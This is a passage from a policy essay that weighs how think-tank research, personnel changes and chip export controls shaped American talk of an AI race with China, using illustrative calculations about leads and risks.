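| Obstacles to military AI, 2024 | Lower | Proposed talks with China |
| General AI by other routes, 2025 | Higher | Urged more varied American research |
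| Requests from the PLA, 2026 | Mixed | Called for faster competition and for diplomacy |

Five of the nine works lowered estimates of China, two raised them and two did some of each. The nine aren't a random sample, so the count can't represent everything CSET and GovAI published, but it shows that the best-known work was not uniformly alarming. The later works are less reassuring than the earlier ones, which may be a change in emphasis or an accurate response to China's progress.

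The research also contradicted some of the companies' claims. CSET estimated that the two militaries spent roughly similar amounts and that American private investment was far higher than China's, which gives little support to Wang's three-to-one ratio.

CSET researchers also disagreed about the controls. *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*, by Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan, describes the shortcomings of the policy that their former colleagues had helped design. Davis dismisses Jack Corrigan's skepticism about computing power as a late attempt by CSET to hedge. But he also says Corrigan had been urging more emphasis on talent since 2021, before the controls existed, which makes the accusation of opportunism hard to sustain.

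Nearly all the publications compare two countries, often with American advantage as the goal. A paper that finds China far behind corrects estimates of its position without questioning the idea of a race. The corrective account is therefore incomplete, because an official can read all these reports, lower his estimate of China and still believe in a race.

### Whether people mattered more than papers

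Davis's account is strongest on the chip controls, where people probably mattered more than papers. CSET alumni were in the government when it wrote the rules, and the final policy departed from their own papers in several ways.

The change of administration in 2025 offers a rough test of whether the technology specialists at the NSC were also behind the race talk. Most of them left. If they had been its main source, the talk should have faded. Instead, the Trump administration declared a race for "global dominance" while it began to loosen the chip controls. The controls depended on particular officials much more than the rhetoric did.

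The new appointees had different connections. David Sacks had invested in Palantir and Meta, Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Their arrival supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's emphasis on companies, at least for 2025. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek released R1 on Trump's first day in office, and the release would have provoked talk of a race under any president. Career histories also don't show what these officials would have believed without their old jobs.

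### Why low estimates can support controls

Someone can doubt China's strength and still favor chip controls, though both sides tend to treat these positions as opposites. A country can only protect a lead it has, so evidence that China is behind may be a reason to restrict its access to chips. In 2024, for example, Sam Bresnick documented the obstacles facing China's military AI and urged Americans to keep the threat in proportion. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, then called the Trump administration's looser chip controls the most worrying part of its technology policy, because they risked long-term advantage for short-term stability.

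A commenter in *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong discussion, took a similar view. He accepted that China was not winning but found it strange that the government was relaxing the controls, which he considered the main constraint on China. On this reasoning, low estimates of China's AI are partly a result of the controls, and they may stop being accurate if officials cite them as a reason to drop the controls.

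The argument has a limit. Suppose Chinese developers close the gap by two months a year without controls and by one month a year with them.

| American lead today | Lead after five years, without controls | Lead after five years, with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | None |
| 7 months | None | 2 months |
| 24 months | 14 months | 19 months |

If all that matters is staying ahead, controls change the outcome only in the middle row. They come too late if the lead is two months, and they are unnecessary for at least five years if the lead is two years. An estimate that China is behind therefore supports controls only with a forecast that China would otherwise catch up. The rates here are invented, and restrictions might instead make China close the gap faster by pushing it to build its own chips.

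How much a small lead matters also depends on what AI will do. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to speed up its own development until a lead of a few months becomes permanent. They think even a modest lead justifies costly measures. People who expect AI to spread gradually, as Ding does, have much less reason to support such measures. The dispute over controls is then mostly about how AI will develop, and better measurements of China's AI can't settle it.

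Aschenbrenner argued that the leading country could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra time on safety. By this reasoning, the same people can favor both restrictions on China and rules for American companies. Davis and Erwin each see only one of these two positions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work, because the Trump administration has pursued dominance while showing little concern for whether a superintelligent system would share its makers' aims.

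Low estimates of China's AI progress weaken the case for racing, as distinct from the case for controls. Suppose rushing American development lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of losing control of AI by 5. Rushing then makes sense only if Chinese dominance would be more than half as bad as losing control. If China is so far behind that rushing lowers the chance of its dominance by only 2 points, dominance would have to be more than two and a half times as bad. Effective altruists who discussed the 2024 recommendation disagreed about how bad the two outcomes are relative to each other. Some thought their colleagues in government saw them as about equally terrible, while another pointed out that China's leaders presumably want people to exist and live well.

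Controls avoid part of this objection because they slow one side without speeding up the other. But Chinese leaders may read them as proof that Washington is racing and respond in kind. An analyst who recommends controls on the basis of a low estimate can therefore reduce fear of China while adding to the rivalry.
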